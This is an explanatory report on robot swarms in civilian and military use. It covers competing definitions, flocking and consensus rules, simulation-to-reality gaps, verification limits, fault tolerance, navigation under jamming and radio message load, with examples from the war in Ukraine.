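# Autonomous robot swarms in civilian and military use: readiness for deployment and security risks

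## What a robot swarm is, and what is often called one

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by exchanging information and deciding among themselves, without a central controller directing each one. The robots may drive, swim or fly. The idea comes from ant colonies, fish schools and bird flocks, in which many animals move and work together with none in charge. Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2020), in *Reflections on the future of swarm robotics*, trace the phrase "swarm robotics" to 1991 and date the field's real growth from about 2000. Early experiments used a handful of machines. By 2014 a research team could make shapes out of a thousand Kilobots, which are small, deliberately simple robots designed for use in such large groups.

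Outside the laboratory, people use "swarm" much more loosely. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* (2026) describes 33,615 drones flying over Sichuan in May 2026 as "a single swarm". The defence company Thales is testing SwarmMaster, which lets drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* (2026). News reports routinely call Russia's night raids on Ukrainian cities swarms. These systems have little in common besides using many aircraft, so readers need to know which kind a writer means before they can judge how close swarms are to deployment.

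Most of the confusion concerns drones. A drone is a vehicle with nobody on board, usually an aircraft; military writers also use the term uncrewed or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV). A quadcopter is a small drone with four rotors that can hover. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera, usually through goggles. In Ukraine, both armies crash cheap FPV quadcopters loaded with explosives into vehicles and trenches. A one-way attack drone carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target, but the term usually means longer-range aircraft such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds under the name Geran. Electronic warfare, the fight over radio signals, includes jamming, which drowns out a control link or satellite navigation signal, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one.

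### Why people want swarms

A swarm is most clearly useful for a job too big for one machine. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of a wildfire, where one group of drones could assess the damage, look for access points and drop firefighting liquid at the same time, and carry on if some failed.

Labour matters at least as much to armies. Robert Tollast, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, writes in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that each Ukrainian drone operator depends on drivers, engineers, bomb assemblers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare. If one operator could direct ten aircraft, the same number of people could fly many more. He adds that onboard chips, cameras and laser sensors for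 navigation have become cheap enough for armies to treat them as expendable.

One lesson of swarm robotics' first two decades, according to Dorigo and colleagues, is that a swarm does not automatically tolerate faults or keep working at larger sizes. Designers have to build in those properties. A swarm is also not strictly necessary to reduce the number of operators, since software could let one person direct many machines that simply follow commands.

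### What each robot does

Each drone in a swarm repeats the same short loop, which *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) divides into four steps. First, the drone reads its sensors to work out where it is and how fast it is moving. Second, it exchanges this information with the other members by radio. Third, its control program computes the others' distance and motion relative to it. Fourth, the program uses these results and the mission's goals to compute a command for this drone alone, and the drone moves. The other drones have meanwhile done the same, so all the positions have changed and the loop starts again.

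The command combines the aims of reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping the group together. These aims often conflict. For example, a drone may have one neighbour two metres to its right, the rest of the group forty metres to its right and the destination straight ahead. To avoid a collision it should move left, to stay with the group it should move right, and to reach the destination it should fly forward. The program combines these movements using weights its designers chose, and the drone follows the result. Specialists call the formation that results emergent behaviour, because no single drone's program specifies it.

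Some swarms work without radio communication. Kegeleirs and Birattari note in *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025) that in many laboratory experiments the robots exchange no data and only detect that a neighbour is present.

### Four arrangements

Robots can move in a crowd for quite different reasons, and four arrangements cover nearly everything that people call a swarm.

In a salvo, many drones launch together and do not coordinate afterwards. Most mass attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine appear to be salvos. Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), finds no public evidence that Shaheds coordinate their choice of targets or redistribute tasks after losses; in general, each one flies its assigned route. Some Russian decoys may relay radio messages during a raid, which he regards as a building block for more advanced systems but not yet a swarm. Mass attacks can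 be very large. Russia's defence ministry reported shooting down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). Nobody could independently verify the figure, and the number of drones does not show whether they coordinated.

A centrally controlled fleet looks far more orderly than a plain salvo because one computer plans all the movements together. In warehouses, for example, a central planner routes hundreds of robots around each other. Drone light shows are also centrally planned, with each aircraft flying a path worked out beforehand. Zhou and Hunt (2026) write in *Facultative Swarming* that central planning yields efficient routes and behaviour that engineers can verify, but is brittle when radio channels fill up or fail. A synchronised attack falls between the fleet and the plain salvo, because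 planners coordinate the timing of many routes in advance but the drones don't communicate with each other in flight.

Single-operator, multi-platform control means that one person directs several robots through software that handles part of the flying, driving or coordination. InternetUA's *Як виглядає рій дронів-убивць зблизька* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report, describes a version that the software company Auterion demonstrated on a Maryland farm. Five quadcopters took off in a V formation. The operator marked five spots on a Cold War British tank in the picture from the lead drone and pressed one button. Each drone then steered itself across the last 200 metres to its own spot, a technique called terminal guidance, and struck with a chalk charge in place of explosives. The report calls this an autonomous swarm, although a person chose the tank and the five places to hit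 it.

A flock of starlings is a familiar example of a decentralised swarm. Thousands of birds fly together, though each responds only to the birds around it. Robots that work this way don't need a constant link to a base, and in a well-designed group, losing one robot doesn't stop the rest. According to Zhou and Hunt, this approach sacrifices the best overall plan and the formal guarantees that industrial certification requires.

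The same robots can also switch between central control and swarming. Zhou and Hunt propose robots that follow a central planner while conditions allow. When jamming, distance or congestion makes the central link a liability, some or all of the robots would switch to swarming. Such a group could therefore count as a swarm at some times and not at others.

### Competing definitions

There is no agreed definition of a robot swarm, and the definitions in use differ in substance. Dorigo and colleagues describe swarm robotics as inspired by self-organising animal groups. Under their strict definition of self-organisation, the pattern of the whole arises solely from interactions among the parts, which follow their rules "using only local information" and without a central authority.

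Serhii Kupriienko heads Swarmer, a Ukrainian company whose coordination software has reportedly been used on combat missions since 2024. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that he defines a swarm as a group in which every member knows everything about all the others and can make decisions independently, with no leader and no single point of failure. He agrees with the academics that a swarm has no leader, but differs on how much each member must know about the others. If each of ten drones tracks the other nine, the group has to take in 90 reports per cycle, and a hundred drones would have to take in 9,900. If each of the hundred tracked only six neighbours, as a local rule might require, the total would be 600.

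His own example is a group of ten drones ordered to find and strike any tanks or electronic warfare systems in a designated area. Under the strictest academic definition, this might not be a swarm. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) sets six conditions: there must be several agents, they must be similar to one another, each must be able to sense and act, they must interact locally, they must produce a recognisable group behaviour, and they must have no leader. According to the paper, robots that know the group's goal and deliberately work towards it fail the no-leader condition. That rule seems hard to apply to any machine sent to do a job. Only four of the thirteen earlier works that the paper compares meet all six conditions.

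Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, told Rozouvan (2026), in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, that swarming is AI-enabled software that coordinates multiple UAVs simultaneously to strike a target without operator involvement. By that standard, Russia has no swarms. It launches hundreds of drones at once, he said, but after 200 kilometres they arrive at different times, which gives defenders time to react. Because his definition requires a strike, it would exclude robots that map a mine. It also doesn't specify where the coordination happens, so a central computer could supply it.

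Tollast, writing for RUSI, includes the operator whom Pavlenko's definition excludes. He treats swarms as the mix of software and hardware that lets one operator control many platforms, and says that "single operator, multi-platform" best describes current technology. He reserves "collectively intelligent" for groups that react to new situations by themselves, and reports that one Ukrainian specialist called the combat swarm "the holy grail".

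Defenders have their own reason to want a broad definition, because an air-defence crew that sees many aircraft approaching cannot tell what links them. *Defining the Swarm* (2022), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military centre that works on NATO terminology, therefore proposes to call any formation of multiple entities a swarm if it displays coordinated behaviour towards an objective, whatever produces the coordination. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* illustrates the crew's problem with six evenly spaced dots travelling round a circle. They could be parts of one turning wheel, objects on fixed tracks, robots that turn one way when they see another robot and the other way when they do not, or robots running a program written to make circles. The motion is identical in all four cases, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching. A definition based on appearance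 therefore suits an air-defence crew but is nearly useless for judging how mature the technology is.

Here is how the definitions sort three systems: a light show, Auterion's demonstration and Kupriienko's example.

| Definition | Light show run by one computer | Five drones, one operator, a marked tank | Ten drones sent to find and strike tanks in an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorigo and colleagues | No | No | Only if each acts on local information |
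| Kupriienko, in Kryzhanivska | No | No | Yes |
| Pavlenko, in Rozouvan | No | No | Yes, if setting the area does not count as involvement |
| Tollast, for RUSI | No | Yes | Yes |
| GAO (three or more drones, any method of control) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint Air Power Competence Centre | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Different uses of the word "swarm" explain part of the dispute over whether swarms are in use in Ukraine. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Ukraine "already uses drone swarm systems". Tollast writes that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and Pavlenko said in July 2026 that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet". Veselov, writing for Militarnyi, takes a position in between and credits Swarmer's system with elements of real swarm behaviour in small groups. Some disagreement would probably remain even with a shared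 definition, because they also differ on how much combat use counts as proof.

Kegeleirs and Birattari would loosen the academic definition. They argue that researchers have simplified their experiments just to keep the label, and that a group with a leader or some central components can still organise itself locally and be more useful in a warehouse. That may well be good engineering advice, but under the looser definition customers would learn less from the word "swarm" about what they have bought.

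### Number, coordination and choice of target

People arguing about whether something is a swarm often mix three questions: how many robots there are, how they coordinate, and who chooses the target. The answers vary independently. In February 2026 a Chinese company set a record by flying 22,580 drones over the city of Hefei from a single computer (DroneXL, 2026). The drones did not coordinate with each other, and people had chosen every figure they drew. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a single Swedish drone selected a target and hit it with the help of a map that people had drawn. In that case software chose the target, which is the choice that worries people most, but the drone was not part of a group.

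Number is the easiest of the three to see and the least informative. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that a research institute of the Chinese state company CETC said of China's own drones that hundreds flying together look impressive but are not necessarily effective in combat.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, shows how an attack with many drones and a large effect can be mistaken for one in which the drones coordinate with each other. Trucks carried 117 quadcopters to the edge of the airfields. Operators flew them remotely and, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, onboard software took over if the signal lagged or failed. Tollast calls the attack "swarm-like". Veselov points out that the drones did not act as a group and that the eighteen months of planning were decisive.

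The choice of target can itself be automated to different degrees. Auterion's operator picked five spots on one tank. In Kupriienko's example, a person sets the area and the kinds of target, and the drones find the particular vehicles. He says that whoever assigns the task remains responsible for making sure that no civilians are there. Targets can also be selected outside the drone, by software that combines many sensor feeds and chooses targets for whatever weapon is within reach. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

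## How robots coordinate without a leader, and why the result is hard to design and verify

### The flocking rule

The program that balances a drone's aims usually contains some version of the flocking rule. At each step, every robot computes its own new velocity as a weighted sum of four terms:

*v* = *w*₁ · goal + *w*₂ · separation + *w*₃ · alignment + *w*₄ · cohesion

Each term is an arrow with a direction and a length. The goal term points towards the destination. Separation points away from any neighbour that is too close, and grows as the gap shrinks. Alignment is the neighbours' average velocity minus the robot's own, so it turns the robot towards their direction of travel. Cohesion points towards the neighbours' average position. The four *w*'s are the designers' weights.

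Suppose robots A, B and C are in a row from west to east, with 2 metres between A and B and 8 metres between B and C. The destination is far to the north. A and B are moving north at one metre per second, and C is moving east at the same speed. Separation acts only between robots less than 4 metres apart, and the length of its vector is 4 metres minus the distance between them. The weights are 1 for the goal, 0.5 for separation, 0.2 for alignment and 0.1 for cohesion. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the east component and the second is the north component.

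| Robot | Goal | Separation | Alignment | Cohesion | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (6, 0) | (−0.3, 0.9) |
| B | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (3, 0) | (1.4, 0.9) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−9, 0) | (−1.1, 1.2) |

For A, the eastward part is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = −0.3, and the northward part is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. One second later, A and B are 3.7 metres apart instead of 2, B and C are 5.5 metres apart instead of 8, and all three are moving north.

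If the cohesion weight is raised to 0.4 and nothing else changes, A flies east at 1.5 metres per second instead of moving slowly west, and C flies back west at 3.8 metres per second. After one second, B and C are 1.9 metres apart and closing at about six metres per second, which leaves a third of a second to avoid a crash. Few people could tell from the formula alone that 0.1 is a sensible weight here and 0.4 is not.

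Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, measured this kind of effect in flight. They flew ten quadcopters outdoors near Bordeaux in April 2025, in gusts of up to 33 kilometres per hour. Each drone responded to its two most influential neighbours, and the team varied only the alignment weight. At low values the drones stayed in a loose cluster but headed in different directions, while at high values they all headed the same way. The change occurred between about 0.1 and 0.2. Near this transition, the group is most responsive to an approaching intruder but also most vulnerable to its own measurement errors. The drones took about 5 seconds to align after the team raised the weight, and about 15 seconds to lose that alignment after it was lowered.

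A separate controller worked out each drone's moves, but the commands went through a control centre on the ground. The flights are therefore good evidence that the rule works, but weaker evidence that such a group can operate without one.

### Agreeing on a value and dividing the work

Robots often need to agree on a number, such as a common heading or the level of a pollutant. The simplest method is consensus by repeated averaging, in which each robot repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. Suppose three robots in a line start with 10, 20 and 60, and only the middle one can hear both others. After one round they hold 15, 30 and 40, and after two rounds 22.5, 28.3 and 35. They eventually agree on about 28.6, which is below the true average of 30 because the middle robot, which started at 20, has more neighbours and so counts for more. The method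 also depends on robots reporting their values honestly, since a robot that kept repeating a false number would pull the others towards it.

Robots can divide up tasks by auction. Each robot announces how much flying time or other resources it would need for a job, and the lowest bidder takes it. Another method gives each robot a threshold, and the robot starts work when a measure of unmet need, such as the size of a pile of parcels, passes that threshold. If the thresholds differ, a few robots respond first and the rest hold back unless the pile keeps growing. Auctions depend more on radio communication, because two robots may take the same job if a bid is lost.

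### From the group's task to each robot's program

These rules each govern a single robot, but the customer wants a result from the group, such as a searched field or a cleared warehouse. Engineers can program only the individual robots, and nobody has a general method for working out which individual rules will produce a given group result. Dorigo and colleagues call this the micro-macro problem and consider it probably the hardest part of the field.

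The oldest way to design a swarm's rules is trial and error. An engineer guesses a rule, simulates the group, changes the rule and repeats. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) reports that engineers often develop swarms this way. This works when there are only a few weights to adjust. With more rules it becomes slow and expensive, and two engineers given the same task may write different programs.

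In automatic design, a computer searches for a way to control the individual robots. In neuro-evolution, a neural network converts each robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds. A basic version called EvoStick starts with 100 random networks, tests each one in a simulated swarm, keeps the best 20, and replaces the other 80 with randomly altered copies of those 20. It repeats this until the computing budget runs out. The designer needs to know how to score the group's performance, but not what each robot should do.

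A more restrictive method, Chocolate, assembles modules that people have already written. It has six behaviours, such as "explore", "stop" and "move towards neighbours", and six conditions for switching between them, such as "the floor is black". A computer searches for a good combination and tunes the settings, but it cannot produce a behaviour that the modules don't allow.

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared nine variants of neuro-evolution with Chocolate, another automatic design method, and with a random walk, in which the robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn by a random amount. Each design method produced ten programs for each of five missions, such as gathering on a black patch or shuttling between two places, and was allowed 200,000 simulation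 runs per program. The team then ran the programs on 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots seven centimetres across, in an arena of about five square metres.

The evolved networks did well in simulation, sometimes better than Chocolate, but on the real robots they did at most slightly better than the random walk. Chocolate's performance also fell on the real robots, but by much less, and it clearly beat all the evolved networks. The more sophisticated evolutionary algorithms gave no useful advantage over EvoStick.

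Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a third form of automatic design. Each robot tries actions, the software rewards it when things go well, and its program shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. This is harder in groups because a reward for the whole group doesn't show which robot earned it, and because each robot's surroundings keep changing as the others learn. In 2025, Kegeleirs and Birattari found few convincing experiments with real robots. They suspect that these methods lose performance outside simulation much as evolved networks do. *EgoSwarm* (2026) instead learns decentralised collaboration from demonstrations by groups of people. In tests, physical robots passed objects to each other, carried loads together and handled large flexible items, which is much closer to useful work than gathering on a black patch.

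### The reality gap and the deployment gap

The collapse of the evolved networks is an extreme case of the reality gap, the loss of performance when control software designed in simulation runs on real robots. The random walk performed about equally well in simulation and on real robots, so a poor simulator was probably not the main cause. Hasselmann and colleagues blame overfitting, because the search found networks that exploited quirks of the simulator. For example, simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck and formed clumps. The real e-pucks also differed slightly from one another, which disrupted the orderly circling seen in simulation. Chocolate had fewer ways to exploit such quirks because its modules limited what it could produce.

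Differences between simulation and reality affect swarms more than single robots, because every small error changes how the robots meet, and the errors then amplify each other. Even a rule with only two adjustable weights can behave differently in flight. In Verdoucq and colleagues' simulation, the drones changed from a loose cluster to an aligned school at an alignment weight of 0.05 to 0.075, about half the value later measured in flight. Someone who chose a weight of 0.1 from the simulation, expecting a well-aligned group, would have got an unstable one.

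Several remedies help somewhat, but physical tests are still necessary. Designers add random noise to the simulated sensors, although all the methods that Hasselmann and colleagues tested already did this. They can also test a program in a second, different simulator and discard it if it fails there. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses measurements from real robots to decide which details the simulator needs, and reports transferring group behaviours to eight robots that cost about $80 each.

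The same problem returns whenever an owner buys a new model of robot. Kegeleirs and Birattari use the broader term deployment gap for the loss of performance when control software moves to any platform other than the one it was designed on. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023), Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues measured this gap with two wheeled robots, the e-puck and the Mercator, which is about three times as large. To give the software a good chance of transferring, they chose robots with equivalent sensors and controls, and with speed and sensor range roughly in proportion to their size. They scaled the arenas to match.

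EvoStick and Chocolate each designed ten programs for every combination of two robot types and three missions, making 120 programs in total. The missions were gathering on a spot, shuttling between places, and repeatedly visiting every cell of a grid. The team ran each program in simulation and on three physical robots, first on the type it was designed for and then on the other type.

In simulation, EvoStick's programs outperformed Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for. When the programs were moved to a different robot, Chocolate's did better because EvoStick's lost significantly more performance. On physical robots, both sets performed worse after the move, but Chocolate's again declined less. Running the design method again for the new robot gave the best results. The peer-reviewed version, *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (Kegeleirs, Garzon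 Ramos and colleagues, 2024), reaches the same conclusion.

These experiments used only three robots per group, and both types drive on flat floors, so the results can't show how much performance would drop between two models of drone, for example. But performance fell even though conditions were about as favourable as they could be for moving software from one type of robot to another. An operator who replaces a fleet should therefore plan to redesign and retest the software, and shouldn't treat the old fleet's record as proof that the new one will work.

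### What physical robots have done

Because simulated results can mislead this badly, experiments with real robots are important even when the swarms are small. In the European Swarm-bots project of 2001 to 2005, up to 20 robots linked into chains and larger structures to pull loads and cross rough ground. A successor project used flying, climbing and driving robots together to find and fetch an object. The thousand Kilobots of 2014 remain the landmark for size, though they worked on a flat surface indoors and had very limited abilities. By 2018 a Hungarian team was flying a flock of 30 drones outdoors.

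Recent experiments are mostly smaller. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveys 330 papers on swarm methods published over five years at four leading conferences. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1%, or about three papers, reported flying more than three drones outdoors. The paper also reports six new outdoor flights of eight drones.

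The outside help that robots get also matters. In *Memory-Efficient 2D/3D Shape Assembly of Robot Swarms* (2025), six and then seven palm-sized drones formed a triangle and an arrow within about 20 seconds, flying indoors while cameras tracked their positions and a PC ran a separate control program for each drone. The paper's main evidence that the method works in large groups comes from simulation. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) simulates up to 48 e-puck robots and runs eight real ones in a three-by-one-metre arena, where changing light, uneven friction and late messages all interfered.

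The four quadcopters in *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) had much less outside help. They flew outdoors, located themselves with laser sensors and did their computing on board, though the onboard computer could compare fewer possible paths per step than the workstation used for simulation. Although there were only four of them, they are arguably better evidence than a thousand Kilobots that a swarm can work where nobody has installed equipment.

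### Why exhaustive checking fails

A customer who can't afford many physical tests might hope instead for a proof that the swarm meets its requirements. The standard method is model checking, in which software checks every state that a simplified model of the system can reach against those requirements. If a state breaks one, the software shows the sequence of steps that led there.

Swarms are hard to verify because their robots can be in so many combinations of states. A single robot with 10 possible states is easy to check, but 20 such robots have 10²⁰ joint states, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. The robots' rules make many of these combinations impossible, but usually leave too many to check.

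*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) shows how soon model checking reaches its limit. It studies a simple rule for keeping a group in radio contact, under which a robot that loses touch with too many others turns round. Earlier work had checked at most three robots on an eight-by-eight grid, which already produced up to 2.8 billion states. The check still showed that the rule doesn't guarantee contact, because one robot can fall into a pattern of movement that never brings it back to the others.

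The team then described every position relative to one robot, so that the same formation in another corner of the grid no longer counted as a new state. On a six-by-six grid, this cut one check from almost ten hours to seven minutes. In one version of the eight-by-eight model, it reduced the number of states by a factor of about 130. Adding a fourth robot would multiply the number of states by 512, more than cancelling that reduction. Each added robot still multiplies the work, although computers have improved a great deal since 2015. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites another line of research in which checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

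If the robots are interchangeable, recording only how many are in each state helps more. For 20 robots with 10 states each, the model then has about ten million combinations, which a computer can handle easily. However, the model no longer shows where any particular robot is or which others are near it, and collisions depend on this information. A proof for one group size also does not necessarily apply to another. According to Antuña and colleagues, the researchers who stopped at three robots had to extrapolate their results to larger groups.

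### What testing can establish

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a swarm is to meet a requirement, rather than proving that it always will. The tester runs the simulation many times and records whether the swarm met the requirement in each run. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) explains that each run is a yes-or-no trial, like a coin toss, so standard statistics can turn the tally into a probability with a margin of error. A thousand runs without a failure support 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. The paper also found that some existing tools use unsound methods to calculate the margin, so their stated confidence can be too high.

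The resulting figure describes the simulated swarm, so it may not hold for real robots because of the reality gap. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, therefore combined several kinds of evidence about one small system. Five robots, each 25 centimetres wide, fetched items in a mock cloakroom less than four metres square. They wandered at random until they found something to carry. One requirement was that no robot ever enter a zone in front of the fire exit.

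The team ran 1,000 simple simulations and 10 detailed ones, fed the results into a model checker, and held five trials with real robots. Every method showed that the robots broke the rule. A robot was in the forbidden zone for an average of 46 seconds out of 200 in the detailed simulation and 73 seconds with real robots. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for an average of 11 seconds in the detailed simulation and 44 seconds with real robots. The simulation detected the violations but badly underestimated how long they lasted, which is a reason to use it for finding faults but to be wary when it finds none.

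The robots' programs had no instructions to block a fire exit or to avoid one. The team suggests marking the exit with a radio beacon and programming the robots to keep away from it. In the simple simulations, the robots also spent more time avoiding obstacles and one another than doing their job.

Robots can instead check their own safety while they work. In Phillips and colleagues' system, each drone regularly computes and broadcasts a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for GPS error. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers. This avoids the explosion of states because each drone looks only a few seconds ahead and compares its box with one neighbour's at a time.

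To test it, the team ordered all eight drones to fly to the same point at the same height, and they stopped without colliding. On average, only about 60% of the expected messages arrived. Each drone sends a new box roughly every half second, so about eight messages fall within the four-second window. If losses were independent, all eight would be lost less than once in a thousand times. But radio losses often come in bursts, and a late warning leaves less room to brake. Six collision-free group flights also can't, on their own, rule out a collision rate as high as 39% per flight at 95% confidence. And a check of this kind covers only collisions, not whether the group will finish its task.

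### Larger groups and broken robots

Swarms don't automatically cope with larger numbers or the loss of members, but Kegeleirs and Birattari complain that researchers often assume they do without verifying it. When Verdoucq and colleagues doubled a simulated group from ten drones to twenty, the alignment weight needed to line the drones up roughly doubled too. A customer who bought ten more drones and kept the old settings could get a disorderly cluster instead of a formation.

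*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) simulated groups of 5, 10 and 20 robots collecting resources while sensors or motors gradually failed in up to 60% of them. Groups of five were generally too small, because the robots spread out to the limit of their radio range and got stuck. The best group size depended on the surroundings. In open space, a robot with a bad motor did little harm to the others. The swarm coped less well when too few working robots remained or when healthy robots depended on a broken one.

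*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) gives a test for whether a swarm tolerates faults. Suppose two robots in a swarm of ten fail. If the swarm still performs better than eight working robots would, it tolerates the fault, since the broken robots still contribute something. If it performs worse, the broken robots are getting in the way, and the owner would be better off removing them.

A partly failed robot can be worse than one that has failed completely, because it can hold back the whole group. In the three-robot flocking example with the original weights, if C's motors fail but its radio keeps working, A and B still count C's position in their cohesion term as they fly north. The pull toward C grows with distance until it cancels the goal term about 20 metres north of C, and A and B hover there until their batteries run down. If C's radio had failed too, they would have continued to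 the destination.

Designers can have robots ignore or replace a faulty member. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) describes a temporary hierarchy in which one robot acts as the "brain" and another automatically takes its place if it fails. The researchers tested the system on real robots and in simulation, with up to two-thirds of the group failing permanently. The replacement procedure makes the system fault-tolerant, but it relies on a hierarchy, so the group is not strictly leaderless.

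## Positioning, communication, power and computing on small robots

The flocking rule requires each robot to have good estimates of its own position and its neighbours'. In many laboratories, overhead cameras provide these positions. Outdoors, the robots have to estimate them using the sensors, radios and processors they can carry. Errors do more damage in a group than on one machine. If two drones report positions that are each ten metres off in opposite directions, the calculated distance between them can be wrong by twenty metres, which makes a separation rule that acts within four metres useless. A robot can instead measure the distance to a neighbour directly with a camera or laser, but only while the neighbour is in view.

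### How a robot finds its position

Most outdoor robots use satellite positioning. A receiver for GPS or a similar system times the signals from at least four satellites and computes its position from them, usually to within a few metres, and the error doesn't grow during a flight. But the signals are so weak by the time they reach the ground that even a portable transmitter can drown them out. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described Russian jammers that protect a valuable target out to 200 or 300 metres, and a strip of electronic warfare systems 60 kilometres wide along the border.

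Jamming has no effect on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get the robot's speed, then adds up the speeds to get the distance travelled. Any constant error is added up too. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position estimate 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten.

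A camera slows this drift. In visual-inertial odometry, software picks out distinctive points such as the corners of windows, tracks them from one image to the next, and uses their apparent movement to correct the inertial estimate. This requires light and visible features. For tunnels and storage tanks with uniform walls, *Not Losing Your Way* (2026) proposes a drone that drops markers on the floor or draws on the walls as it goes. These marks don't help when the camera can't see them, and the drone's own propellers can stir up enough dust to reduce visibility.

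Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) describe a demanding test of drone navigation without satellite positioning in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*. SPRIN-D, a German government innovation agency, challenged teams to fly a drone along a nine-kilometre course at a Bavarian airbase, staying below 25 metres. The drones could weigh up to 25 kilograms, far more than a typical FPV drone. Only three of the nine teams' drones flew autonomously for more than 100 metres, and two of those drifted so badly that they reached at most two of the flags marking the route.

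The winning drone scanned trees and buildings with a laser and matched their outlines to a height map made from public data. This typically kept its position error to about 11 metres or less, while the estimate from its camera, inertial sensors and compass was up to 53 metres off. In open fields it found little to match and relied mostly on that estimate. Its longest flight covered less than 1.4 kilometres in 16 minutes before the battery ran low. At the same speed, the full course would have taken an hour and three quarters. The team says the drone flew slowly partly because its map of nearby obstacles was too small.

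Aircraft that fly higher can find their position by comparing the view below with stored satellite images. According to CSIS, some of Ukraine's long-range attack drones do this along routes with more than a thousand waypoints. Near the ground, roofs, walls and trees look too different from the satellite images, and competitors who tried the method at the airbase found it highly unreliable.

A group could also correct its members' drift by sharing maps. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot builds a map as it travels and corrects its estimated position when it recognises a place it has visited before. If robots pool their maps, each can also correct its position at places that only the others have visited. Kegeleirs and Birattari report that this has only recently begun to work in swarms, and only under constrained, highly structured conditions. The maps also take up memory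 and radio time. Werner and colleagues tried two leading single-robot SLAM programs in simulation, and both performed much worse beyond a kilometre because their demands grew with the area covered.

| Method | Smoke or darkness | Featureless surroundings | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | No effect | No effect | Fails |
| Inertial sensors alone | No effect | No effect | No effect, but the error grows quickly everywhere |
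| Camera with inertial sensors | Falls back on inertial sensors | Falls back on inertial sensors | No effect |
| Laser scans matched to a height map | Works in the dark, but thick smoke blocks the beam | Finds nothing to match | No effect |
| Shared mapping | Depends on the robots' sensors | Robots can't recognise each other's places | Robots can't exchange maps |

Combining several methods covers more of these cases, but each extra sensor adds weight and uses power.

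### How many messages a swarm needs

Under Kupriienko's definition, all drones in a swarm track each other. If each of *n* drones reports to all the others, the swarm sends *n*(*n* − 1) messages per round. That is 600 messages for 25 drones and 9,900 for 100, an increase of more than sixteenfold. If each drone tracks only six neighbours, 100 drones need 600 messages per round.

This arithmetic may explain some of the trouble Ukrainian units had with early swarms. According to DroneXL's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, officers described drones that overloaded their networks by exchanging too much data. The units had tested Swarmer's software with up to 25 drones, and the company was aiming for more than 100. The account doesn't give the size of the groups that had the problem or say what they were sending, so large messages such as images may have contributed as much as the number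 of messages.

Broadcasting reduces radio traffic because one transmission reaches every robot within range. A hundred robots then need only 100 transmissions per round, although each robot still has to process 99 incoming reports. But robots spread over several kilometres can't all receive each other's broadcasts. They can form a mesh network, in which each robot relays messages for the others, but relaying also uses radio time. If all 100 robots repeated every message once, there would be 10,000 transmissions per round. Mesh software therefore has to limit which robots relay each message.

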